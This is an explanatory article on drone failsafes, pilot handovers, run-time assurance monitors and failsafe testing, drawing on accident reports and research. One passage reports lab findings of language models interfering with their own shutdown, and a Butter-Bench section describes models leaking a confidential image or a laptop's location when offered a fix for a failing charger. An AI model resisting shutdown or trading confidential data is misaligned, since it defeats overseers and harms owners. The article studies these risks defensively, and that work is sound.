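On 27 June 2023, a pilot lost control of a Malloy T150 within seconds of taking over from an automatic return. The T150 is a cargo drone with eight motors and a maximum takeoff weight of 123 kg. According to the AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024), the pilot was practising over farmland near Lincoln in stabilised mode, in which the throttle stick controls thrust directly. A colleague watched the data at a ground station.

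The geofence was only 40 m high. The colleague saw the drone approaching the top and warned the pilot by radio, but in words the pilot didn't immediately understand. The ground station could also sound an alert when the mode changed, which the pilot would have heard over the radio, but the alert was off. The accident then took 12 seconds:

1. The drone crossed the fence and entered return mode, which starts with a 2 m climb.
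2. The pilot lowered the throttle to stop the climb, eventually to 2.6%. The sticks have no effect in return mode, so this changed nothing.
3. His colleague told him that the drone was returning. He flicked the mode switch to loiter, in which the software holds the drone's position, and 0.6 seconds later back to stabilised.
4. The throttle worked again, and it was still at 2.6%. The drone dropped and rolled.
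5. He pushed the throttle to 100% in less than a second. The drone overcorrected and pitched up to 85° while rolled 60° to one side.
6. He switched to loiter, but the drone was too far from level for the software to recover it. It was heading towards the crew, so he closed the throttle, and it hit the ground about 50 m away.

The drone weighed 55 kg without cargo, and its motors could lift 240 kg. If thrust rises in proportion to the throttle, it needed about 23% throttle to hover. At 2.6%, the motors supported only about a ninth of its weight. At 100%, they produced thrust of more than four times its weight, and with the drone leaning by 60°, most of that force pushed it sideways. Real motors don't respond in exact proportion, but 2.6% and 100% are so far from 23% that this hardly matters.

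The same stick position therefore had very different effects:

| Mode | Throttle stick near the bottom |
|---|---|
| Return | No effect |
| Loiter | At most a controlled descent |
| Stabilised | Almost no thrust, so the drone falls |

The pilot was confused about the mode until his colleague spoke. He then knew the mode and how to leave it, but the AAIB describes him cancelling the geofence return without conscious awareness of the throttle setting. Pilots at this operator routinely cancelled these returns to save time, and the low 40 m fence probably encouraged the habit. Nothing about the airspace required a limit that low, and the operator's authorisation allowed 120 m.

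The operator now teaches pilots to switch to loiter when they cancel an automatic mode, so that the throttle setting doesn't matter. It has stopped using stabilised mode, which the manufacturer regarded as a fallback for multiple sensor failures. It also now uses standard radio phrases, requires audible alerts to be on, and chooses a suitable geofence for each flight.

The operator's safety case relied on the geofence to limit six risks but contained no procedure for a breach. The AAIB asked the Civil Aviation Authority to check for such gaps before approving flights. The Authority accepted the recommendation in October 2024 and planned to change its guidance, according to the AAIB's *UAS Malloy Aeronautics T150 Safety Recommendation Document* (2025).

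These changes are sensible, but most depend on people remembering them. The software could also make the handover safer by keeping the thrust at its automatic level, with a message to raise the throttle, until the pilot moves the stick to a matching position. The delay would have to be short, and the pilot would need a way to skip it, because a pilot who switches to manual after a sensor failure may need control at once.

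### HIFuzz and the 734-foot flyaway

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe in *HIFuzz* how one of their research drones, while flying autonomously in spring 2023, crossed a geofence for which the pilot had set no action. The drone switched to stabilised mode. Because the pilot had left the throttle slightly above neutral, it climbed, eventually reaching 734 feet (224 m), when the legal limit was 400 feet. The pilot also lost track of its path and was slow to step in.

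The team responded by building HIFuzz, a method for finding designs in which ordinary human mistakes lead to accidents. It adapts fuzz testing, in which programmers feed software many varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. In HIFuzz, the inputs are things a pilot might do, such as changing modes at a bad moment. The testing has three stages.

- Simulated people in simulated flight. Software plays the pilot and sends the commands that a real controller would send, as soon as the drone reaches a chosen mode and phase of flight. The team ran 700 tests out of about 160,500 possible combinations, grouped the results into nine clusters, and selected 29 tests for the next stage.
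- Real people in simulated flight. Two researchers repeated the 29 tests with a handheld controller, while a phone app told them what to do and when. Four reviewers judged 19 of the outcomes problematic and 10 acceptable. They had initially disagreed about 12.
- Real flight. Before a test reaches the field, the team has to assess its hazards and fix the faults that simulation has revealed. They had flown one such test when they published, and it confirmed that a fix worked.

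The pilot used the kill switch in three tests. One drone landed immediately, as the team wanted, and another flew home. In the third test, the onboard software countered the pilot's commands until the drone crashed. The team had not anticipated this conflict. They also hadn't realised that one switch position on the controller would put the drone in a mode where it no longer responded to that controller. Other tests exposed missing failsafe settings and mode changes that the drone didn't announce.

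Five of the 29 tests involved wrongly positioned sticks. The throttle errors arose because PX4 by default requires the throttle to be fully down before the motors start, but a pilot who takes over in flight needs it at neutral. The team had told pilots to move it to neutral during takeoff. Pilots supervising several drones almost always moved it, but often left it slightly out of place. The team decided a reminder wouldn't be enough, so they changed the takeoff routine to accept a neutral throttle and added a warning for a stick left elsewhere.

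HIFuzz tests a drone's response to human actions better than it tests how people react to the drone. The app tells testers what is about to happen, so they aren't surprised, and both testers were on the team that built the system. The real-flight stage has also been used too little to show how much it adds.

A later method from the same group, SaFUZZ, focuses on timing. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes 11,160 simulated tests of a search-and-rescue drone system. The tests revealed seven faults in how the system handled changes of mode or state, and an eighth in PX4.

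One of these faults made the drone ignore a pilot who tried to take over during takeoff. The attempt failed in every run when it came within the first second, in 65% of runs between one and five seconds, and in none between five and ten. The team tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real drone, and four occurred again, including this one. The other two involved geofences, which the simulator probably models poorly. In 18 months of ordinary development, including hundreds of real flights, the system's developers had found only one of the seven faults.

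The takeoff fault matters for the display too. A pilot who has moved the switch to manual will assume the drone is in manual, so the display should show the autopilot's actual mode and sound an alarm if it differs from the switch setting.

### How people respond to a sudden handover

Designers can't assume that an operator will respond at once. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on automated cars, found that the mean time to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. A ten-second countdown is therefore more than enough in most of the situations studied, but not all. A drone pilot may also need more time than a driver, for example to work out which way a distant drone is facing.

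*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a study in which Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots of crewed aircraft on a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. When the event was unexpected, the pilots took longer to respond and carried out the correct procedure less well.

Offering fewer choices can help an operator under pressure. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), Faas, Bergs and colleagues tested this online with 274 people, who watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone. Each video included an alert about a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds after the alert, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine videos, the available actions always included the correct one.

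People with one available action decided faster and more accurately. The experiment guaranteed the gain in accuracy, because their only option was the right one. The more useful result is that cutting the list from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve speed or accuracy. People with one action also felt less in control than the other groups, with a gap of half a point to one point on a seven-point scale by the last video.

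*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with one action felt less responsible than the others did for the crash that always ended the tenth video. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. The one-action group's reaction is reasonable, but it fits badly with laws that keep the pilot responsible during a landing that nobody can cancel.

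The participants were not required to have drone experience and faced no real losses, so trained pilots may behave differently. The simulated AI was also more reliable than a real failsafe. At Garstang, the only action the drone allowed the operator to take may have been wrong.

### Training the pilot or changing the design

CHIRP sees pilots' understanding of the drone's control logic as a common theme in the Poole accident and the Global Hawk crash, and advises pilots to read and understand the manual. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers and colleagues call blaming the operator "very shortsighted", because a design that doesn't allow for normal mistakes will eventually cause an accident.

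They disagree less than this suggests. CHIRP also asks whether manufacturers disclose enough about their control logic, which DJI had not done at Poole. CHIRP's advisory board, commenting on the T005 accident, says that few programmers can write software from a user's perspective.

The T150 accident shows the difference between the two views more clearly. CHIRP's *Loss of control following geofence breach* argues that the pilot would never have moved the switch if he had known what would happen, and suggests more ground school and practice on the type. But he knew the switch would give him manual control, and he used it for that reason. More teaching about flight modes might not have made him look at the throttle. A handover that allowed for a badly placed throttle stick would have protected him whether or not he looked.

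The Global Hawk crash also supports changing the design, because a highly trained military crew still made the error. Where a mistake is easy to make and software can make it harmless, changing the software is a better remedy than more training. CHIRP concludes from the crash that civilian pilots flying beyond visual line of sight will need training of a very high standard, which may also be true.

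Pilots still need training for decisions that software can't make, such as whether to accept a return at all, and that training should include unexpected events. The T150's operator required two hours of flying every 90 days, on any drone, and left pilots to choose which weaknesses to practise. An instructor could instead trigger a return without warning, at a safe height, and watch whether the pilot checks the throttle before taking over.

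## Keeping the safety routine outside the main controller

On most small drones, the failsafes are part of the autopilot, so a fault in the autopilot can disable them too. The home-built quadcopter described earlier lost all its failsafes when vibration stopped it from tracking its attitude. Run-time assurance reduces this risk with a separate, simpler program called a monitor, which checks what the main controller is about to do and switches to a trusted backup just before the machine would break a limit. The main controller can be a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network.

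Ancel (2022), describing NASA research on small drones, says that a safety monitor must be independent of the system it checks, simpler than that system, and less likely to fail. In that research, the monitor checks an off-the-shelf autopilot, the kind of software many owners trust to run their failsafes. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which the safety software ran independently of the autopilot and could start an emergency action by itself or through the pilot.

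### How the switch works

An early version of this design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it keeps a system under control even if its advanced controller has bugs. A Simplex monitor repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as a descent speed.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's position and speed a moment later if it carries out that action.
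3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If so, the proposed action goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Let x be the machine's current state, p the proposed action, b the backup's action, and F(x, p) the predicted state one step later. S is the set of safe states. The rule, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives in a similar form, is:

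use p if F(x, p) is in S; otherwise use b

The definition of S matters most. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car is still within its limits because it hasn't hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid hitting it. S therefore contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

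Suppose a drone has to stay at least 2 m above the ground, and its backup slows a descent at 3 m/s². If h is its height and v its descent speed, a descending drone is in S when

h − v² ÷ (2 × 3) ≥ 2

The monitor runs ten times a second. Because of a fault, the main controller keeps proposing a descent at 6 m/s. The drone needs 36 ÷ 6 = 6 m to stop from that speed, so its predicted height must be at least 8 m.

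| Time | Height | Predicted height 0.1 s later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 19.4 m | Descent continues |
| 1.9 s | 8.6 m | 8.0 m | Descent continues |
| 2.0 s | 8.0 m | 7.4 m | Backup takes over |
| 4.0 s | 2.0 m | | Drone has stopped |

At 3 m/s, the drone would need only 1.5 m to stop, and the backup wouldn't take over until about 3.5 m. A fixed floor of 8 m would prevent the same crash, but it would stop the pilot from inspecting anything lower, however slowly the drone flew.

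A real drone needs more room. If its motors take half a second to respond, it falls another 3 m before they do, so the backup has to take over at 11 m. The monitor would also prevent every landing, so it needs an exception for landings and a reliable way to detect them.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the drone is back in S, the faulty controller will propose the same descent, and control may switch back and forth many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" design, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. For this drone, the condition could be that a person has checked the fault.

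### Proving only the small part safe

Run-time assurance can make a complex controller easier to approve, because engineers can concentrate on proving that the monitor, switch and backup are safe. They don't have to repeat that proof whenever the main controller changes. The standards organisation ASTM International published a practice for drones, F3269, in October 2017. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, describes run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for a complex function. Its appendixes include ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot as examples.

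Engineers may not have to prove the backup safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. The machine stores the last escape plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup's next plan fails. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety guarantee still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

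### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

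The jet's designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues list them with more detailed rules under each:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a system it depends on has failed.
2. **Do not interfere.** The recovery must not start during a landing, and the system must tell the pilot when a recovery begins and ends.
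3. **Prevent collisions.** The system starts a recovery when the predicted escape path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

Preventing collisions is the collision avoidance system's lowest priority. The system runs on every flight but is needed on very few, so an unnecessary recovery would usually endanger a pilot who was flying safely. Hobbs and colleagues say this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

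The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. A "min" mode for low flying uses smaller buffers and gives less protection. NASA says the system "locks the controls" during a recovery, but Defence Blog reports that the system in service has a pilot override. The lock probably blocks ordinary stick movements but not a deliberate override. That would be sensible, because an unconscious pilot might slump against the stick.

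The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, officially credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher, unofficial count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the F-22s was flying in Alaska in June 2020 when its pilot reportedly became disoriented, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Each count depends on judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time.

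Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560. Even at that rate, the system would be well worth having.

### Why it waits until the last moment

A recovery that starts early leaves more room for error, but it interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose. To find the right moment, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just clear the ground, and set the limit at 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts a recovery only when less than that remains, an attentive pilot should already have pulled up.

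Waiting therefore avoids most conflicts over control. The system does not need to act when the pilot is paying attention, so if it does act, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. One pilot said during the system's development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off, which would leave them with no protection.

Drone designers can't apply this to every failsafe. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, but the search drone's operator in the earlier example had a good reason to stay after the drone should have started home. Delaying the return would not resolve that conflict. Waiting works better for a forced landing, provided the battery reading is accurate, which it was not at Tilbury.

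### NASA's ranked monitors

An aircraft may need separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and these monitors can call for opposite manoeuvres. Combining them in one program could avoid such conflicts, but Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on the problem, argues in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that the combined program would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system.

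NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) therefore keeps the monitors separate and ranks them during the flight:

1. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to break its particular limit.
2. It calculates the consequence of not getting control, using weights chosen by a regulator or another authority.
3. A selector gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
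4. Once the danger has passed, the main controller gets control back.

NASA's "Moral Compass" selector only picks the largest number. People make the moral judgement when they choose the weights. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog links a mid-air collision to loss of life and a ground collision to loss of property. With those weights, a drone would risk hitting the ground to avoid another aircraft. That is reasonable over empty desert, but over a crowded street a ground collision could kill people too. The weights therefore need to change with location, which EVAA allows. Drone autopilots that rank their actions or faults in a fixed order can't adjust for location.

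Flight tests began in May 2017 on a small uncrewed aircraft. Skoog's slides show it following a planned route with a geofence, a no-fly zone, a 600-foot obstacle and terrain to avoid. They list handling conflicts between monitors as an achievement of the tests. This shows that the switching worked in the air, but the slides don't include how many conflicts occurred or how often the aircraft handled them well.

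The pandemic kept the team from completing a later round of flight tests, so it used simulators. According to NASA, the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far better than the standards then under consideration for small drones. NASA also says the forced-landing function did as well as human pilots or better in rural and wilderness areas. NASA does not make this claim about towns, where a safe landing place is much harder to find.

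A system that deals with one danger at a time can also break a less important limit unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that crosses a geofence because it avoids the ground first. A combined system might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, though it would cost more and take longer to develop. NASA's approach seems better when the lesser limit protects something minor, but the extra cost of a combined system may be justified when both limits protect people.

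### When a learned model runs the robot

Engineers can't test a large neural network on every possible input, and it has no written rules for them to inspect. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) therefore treats the learned part as the "complex function" in ASTM's design and monitors it for unintended behaviour. Shield AI (2025) says it has tested this approach in flight, with a set of monitors between its AI pilot, Hivemind, and the aircraft's flight control software.

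Many robots that use a language model give it a list of commands, such as "drive", "take photo" and "dock". If docking is only an item on that list, the robot recharges only when the model issues the command. If a person's order to stop arrives as a text message, the robot keeps moving until the model has read the message and responded correctly. A slow reply or a lost internet connection could cause an accident.

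The failsafe and the stop path must not pass through the model. The battery monitor should read the battery directly and be able to override the model's movement commands. The stop button should have its own connection to the motor controller. The model can request a stop, but it should not be able to cancel one, change a threshold or restart the motors. Language models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, which is another reason for this separation.

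A conventional drone can also need a way to stop that doesn't depend on its main controller. In *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018) describe a runaway drone whose controller kept it in the air while the operator could not control it. They propose a mechanical device that cuts off parts of the propellers, forcing the drone down whatever its software does, but leaves just enough surface to slow the descent.

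### A language model with a failing dock

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues tested language models on a small wheeled robot in an office. The tasks included finding a package, delivering butter and returning to a charging dock. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 trials, or 40%, while people controlling the same robot remotely averaged 95%. The accidents are more useful to a designer than the scores, which are a poor guide to current models because the tested models are now more than a year old and each task had only five trials.

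During early development, the robot's dock malfunctioned while its battery was running low. The software told the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to dock. After the first two failures, the model sensibly recommended that a person check the dock. The software kept repeating the instruction, and eventually, with the battery at 19%, the model produced pages of jokes, fake error messages and a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

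The text is weak evidence that the robot had any drive to survive, even though it can easily be read as panic. The practical problem was that nothing outside the model handled the failed dock. A fixed routine without a language model could have stopped after three attempts, parked the robot out of the way, alerted a person and shut the robot down before the battery was damaged.

The researchers later made models believe the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, possibly without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the picture but gave the laptop's location. The researchers don't report making the same requests with a full battery, so the test doesn't show that the low battery made any difference. Still, an attacker has less to bargain with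 if the robot's charging doesn't depend on the model.

The models also drove the robot down stairs. Telling them that it had wheels helped, but in another case a model drove off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. A downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels at a drop could prevent both accidents without the model having to recognise stairs.

### Guardrails for a drone swarm

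In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues use language models to interpret clues during a search for a missing person. To illustrate the models' limits, they gave one an AI-generated picture of a damaged blue bicycle and a prompt saying that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. They asked it twice whether the bicycle was relevant, and it answered yes once and no once.

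The system puts each clue through several stages. The model assesses the clue's relevance, suggests what it means for the search and proposes a plan. Another stage lists safety, legal and ethical concerns, and a further one identifies decisions that need a person, such as approval to enter prohibited airspace. Fixed rules then determine whether the drones can go ahead.

These guardrails are useful for deciding where to search, but some of them depend on the language model. If the model fails to identify a decision that needs a person's approval, the system skips that step. A geofence outside the model should still keep the drones out of prohibited airspace. The model can help plan around that boundary, but it shouldn't be the only thing enforcing the boundary.

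A plan can also be unsafe even if every movement is safe. For example, a model might send a robot through empty rooms until it no longer has enough charge to return. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier monitors mainly checked for immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough budget to finish the mission. For a battery-powered robot, that check should include the energy needed to reach the dock, much like PX4's distance-aware return.

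### False readings and false alarms

A separate monitoring program doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller. If the height sensor in the descending drone reads 3 m too high, the backup takes over at a true height of 5 m instead of 8 m. The drone needs 6 m to stop, so it hits the ground at about 2.4 m/s. When Amazon's delivery drones cut their motors over Oregon, a monitor using the same lidar readings would probably have registered a landing too.

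Auto GCAS has a similar weakness. According to AFRL, it relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, so it presumably can't avoid a mast that isn't on the map. It also checks the systems that supply its data, because a navigation fault could make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. If it finds a fault, it won't start a recovery. That is safer than acting on bad data, but the pilot needs to know that the protection is gone.

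A larger buffer makes a monitor less sensitive to errors but blocks more useful work. With an extra 5 m, the drone in the example could not go below 7 m even at a very slow speed, so it could no longer inspect a ground-floor window.

Rare false alarms can still outnumber real emergencies. If a drone is about to hit the ground on one flight in 10,000 and its monitor intervenes needlessly on one in 1,000, about ten of every eleven interventions will be false. Operators may then start to cancel them all. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door, which can reopen needlessly many times a day with little harm.

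A monitor also adds cost, parts that can fail and another possible target for hackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly can do the job. A warehouse cart that follows a painted line at walking pace may need only a bumper switch that cuts power to its wheels.

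## Testing the routines and reading the accident record

An engineer can test a warehouse cart's bumper switch by pushing the cart against a wall. A drone's failsafes take far more work to test, because the same trigger may need a different response in each flight mode, and a response that is safe at 60 m can cause a crash at 1 m. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests and finish with the most dangerous, in this order: a table on paper, simulation, simulated faults, tests with people, and flight.

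### A table of every trigger in every mode

The table sets every trigger against every mode, and the designer writes the intended action in each cell. Part of one for a small camera drone might look like this:

| Trigger | Pilot flying by hand | Automatic mission | Already returning | Already landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | Hold, then return | Hold, then return | Keep returning | Keep landing |
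| Critical battery | Land | Land | Land | Keep landing |
| Radio link lost | Hold, then return | Hold, then return | Keep returning | Keep landing |
| Position lost | Hold height, pilot corrects drift | Descend | Descend | Keep descending |

These four triggers and four modes make 16 cells. Two triggers can also occur at once, which adds six pairs in each mode, or 24 more cells. A drone with ten triggers and eight modes has 80 cells, plus 360 for pairs. For each cell, the designer should also note how the operator can cancel the action, what the screen shows, and whether the action continues after the trigger clears.

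The most useful cells are the ones nobody knows how to fill in. A row for "home point inside a restricted zone" would have revealed the problem at Young Harris before anyone flew. A column for "less than 3 m above the ground" is also worth adding, because starting a return that low has caused crashes in simulation and in real flights.

### Running the table in simulation

PX4's browser simulator lets an owner check much of the table without hardware. The owner enters the drone's settings and vehicle type, picks the intended mode and switches on a condition such as a low battery. The page shows the action the drone would take, and the owner can change modes or move the sticks to see what cancels it. Delays run in real time, so a hold lasts as long as it would in flight.

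The web page follows the latest version of PX4, which may differ from the drone's. This matters for settings such as the distance-aware return, whose default has changed between versions. Owners can run the simulator on their own computer to test a specific version.

The simulator also takes the condition as given, so it can show that a drone with a critical battery will land, but not whether the drone will detect the problem in time. At Tilbury, the drone correctly began to land, but only six seconds before the power failed.

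A full flight simulation adds a virtual aircraft, sensors and surroundings. Its results can vary from run to run. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated over 5,000 flights with PX4's obstacle avoidance and found that borderline tests could pass in one run and fail in the next. If a fault appears in one run in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

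1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

A drone can pass a test run and still show warning signs. Khatiri and colleagues found that 64% to 89% of the unsafe moments they examined followed erratic steering commands. But only 50% to 74% of the erratic episodes led to an unsafe moment, so a tester who looks only for collisions will overlook many near misses.

### Failing the sensors on purpose

The next step is to cause a failure during the simulated flight. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a review of 394 bug reports from 2016 to 2019 for the ArduPilot and PX4 software. Removing duplicates, vague reports and problems with development tools left 215. Bugs in how the software handled a failed sensor made up 20% of the 215, but 40% of those that caused a crash.

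Most of the other bugs were logic errors, and 90% of those had no visible symptoms in flight. Nearly half of the sensor bugs, 47%, appeared with default settings and hardware, so a simple test could have found them. These percentages cover only reported bugs, and both projects have changed a good deal since.

These routines are hard to test because there are so many possible tests. A drone with seven sensors has 127 combinations of failed sensors. If it reads them 1,000 times a second, there are 127,000 different failures to try for each second of flight, or about 15 million for a two-minute flight. Most would give the same result, because the drone is running the same code from one moment to the next.

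Taylor and colleagues therefore made sensors fail around changes of mode, when different code takes over. With six mode changes and one moment tested at each, the same flight needs only 762 tests. Their tool, Avis, found ten previously unknown bugs, and the developers had confirmed two of them by the time the paper appeared. The researchers also put five known bugs back into the software. Avis found all five, while a competing method that used statistics to choose its tests found none.

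A drone running ArduPilot was finishing a landing when its inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, failed. The software detected the failure and started a return to home using GPS. This failsafe worked well at normal heights, where GPS is accurate enough for simple manoeuvres, but GPS height readings are too imprecise for a climb that starts just above the ground, and the drone crashed. The researchers could reproduce the crash whenever the sensors failed below 2 m. The software should have checked the drone's height first and let the landing finish.

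Avis tests only failures in which a sensor stops sending data, its driver reports the failure, and the sensor stays off. Software should be able to handle this, so any crash is clearly due to a fault in the software. Real sensors often keep sending wrong readings instead, which Avis does not test.

### Language models that search for logic flaws

Some flaws appear even when every sensor works. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to search PX4 and ArduPilot for commands that do something other than what the operator asked. One model reads the code that a command affects and suggests a possible flaw. A second writes a test and runs it in a simulator. A third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

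In a small trial, GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it only the relevant passages of code, but none of the four models they tried found it in the full files.

The search started with 428 suggestions:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions from the first model | | 428 |
| Needed hardware that the simulator lacks, such as a winch | 235 | 193 |
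| Rejected after the log analysis | 46 | 147 |
| Rejected by two human experts | 40 | 107 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 105 |

The experts rejected more than a quarter of the flaws that had passed the automatic checks, so a developer can't accept the tool's output without checking it. The log analysis also missed 6 of 25 real flaws in a separate test, so some of the 46 suggestions it rejected may have been correct.

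Liang and colleagues sort the 105 flaws into four categories:

- **Poor handling of inputs (57).** PX4 accepts a circular geofence with a negative radius, for example.
- **Conflicting information inside the software (29).** One part of the autopilot acts on a change that another part has missed.
- **Departures from the MAVLink standard (11).** The autopilot reads part of a message differently from the way the standard defines it.
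- **Safeguards that the software fails to apply (8).** Some commands skip the geofence check, for example.

The last category is the smallest, but flaws in the other categories can also make a safety routine fail. One affects the pause command in PX4. When the operator pauses a mission, one part of the software switches the mode to hold, while another may still be using the next waypoint as its target. If the two act in the wrong order, the screen shows "hold" but the drone keeps flying. An operator who paused to avoid an obstacle would have no reason to try anything else until the drone got uncomfortably close to it. A test of the pause command therefore has to check that the drone itself stops.

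PX4 also doesn't reliably check the home point if the operator moves it into a no-fly zone during a flight, so a later return can take the drone into the zone. After a similar mistake at Young Harris, DJI's software instead stopped the drone from completing its return. Checking the home point when the operator sets it would prevent both problems.

In the third case, a PX4 drone flies through a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. Wind or momentum carries it into the zone ahead, so the geofence routine pushes it back. It overshoots into the zone behind, and the routine pushes it forward again. The drone can keep going back and forth until the operator takes over or, presumably, the battery runs low. Because each push is reasonable on its own, testing one fence at a time would not reveal the problem.

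Liang and colleagues report no fixes for any of the 105 flaws. Some of the flaws in *Mission (Im)Possible* also appear in a June 2026 post on PX4's forum about version 1.16.1, *MAVLink commands that silently produce wrong behavior despite accepting the upload*. By then, a PX4 maintainer had confirmed one of the shared flaws, in a command for circling a point, as non-standard behaviour. Two other flaws had received no reply, including one that makes a planned 30-second delay end immediately. The post doesn't cover the three cases above, so owners should assume that all three remain until a test on their own version shows otherwise.

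According to the same post, PX4 lists flight termination among its modes, but an outside program, such as a separate safety monitor, can't select it with the standard command for changing modes. An engineer who relied on that command without testing it would have a monitor that could detect an emergency but not end the flight.

### Tests with people, then flight

Simulated people can send commands at bad moments, as in HIFuzz, but only real people can misread a message or forget which mode they are in. Some participants should not know which fault is coming. The tester can pause the simulation to question them, as in *FleetScape*, and should also ask how they would cancel the automatic action. If several people give the same wrong answer, the designer should change the message before anyone flies.

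Flight tests should begin close to the pilot, over empty ground, with one trigger at a time. The tester can check the low-battery return safely by raising its threshold to 60%, so that the drone turns back with plenty of charge, and restoring the setting afterwards. The radio-loss test needs more care because the pilot has to give up control.

A geofence test at Onllwyn in Wales on 17 March 2025 shows what can go wrong. The operator flew a Velos V3, a helicopter drone weighing up to 25 kg, across the fence to check how the drone would respond. It was the drone's first flight with a new 250-watt transponder, a radio that broadcasts its position to other aircraft. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) reprints the AAIB's report. Checks earlier that day had found problems with both control links. The crew replaced a broken antenna mount, moved the transponder, turned off some nearby network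 equipment and removed the SIM cards from the backup link, which presumably left the drone without a backup.

The drone reported two radio failsafe errors before it reached the fence and a third after crossing it. It then flew to a rally point and began to land. The pilot switched it back to automatic flight to finish the route. Its flight mode then changed twice without a command, and it fell and burned. The AAIB thought interference from the transponder was the likely cause.

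The crew was testing two new things at once, so a radio fault could easily disrupt the fence test. They also had no clear stopping point. A crew should agree beforehand which events end a test, and an unexpected radio failsafe should be one of them. The drone was already landing when the pilot resumed the route, and that landing was probably its best chance of getting down intact.

### What accident reports can show

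Even careful tests leave out situations that nobody thought of, and accident reports can reveal some of these. The reports differ greatly in depth. AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) counts 198 final reports in 2025, covering all types of aircraft. Only 16 came from field investigations. Another 49 came from correspondence investigations, which rely more on information that the people involved send in, and 133 were "record-only" entries of a few sentences.

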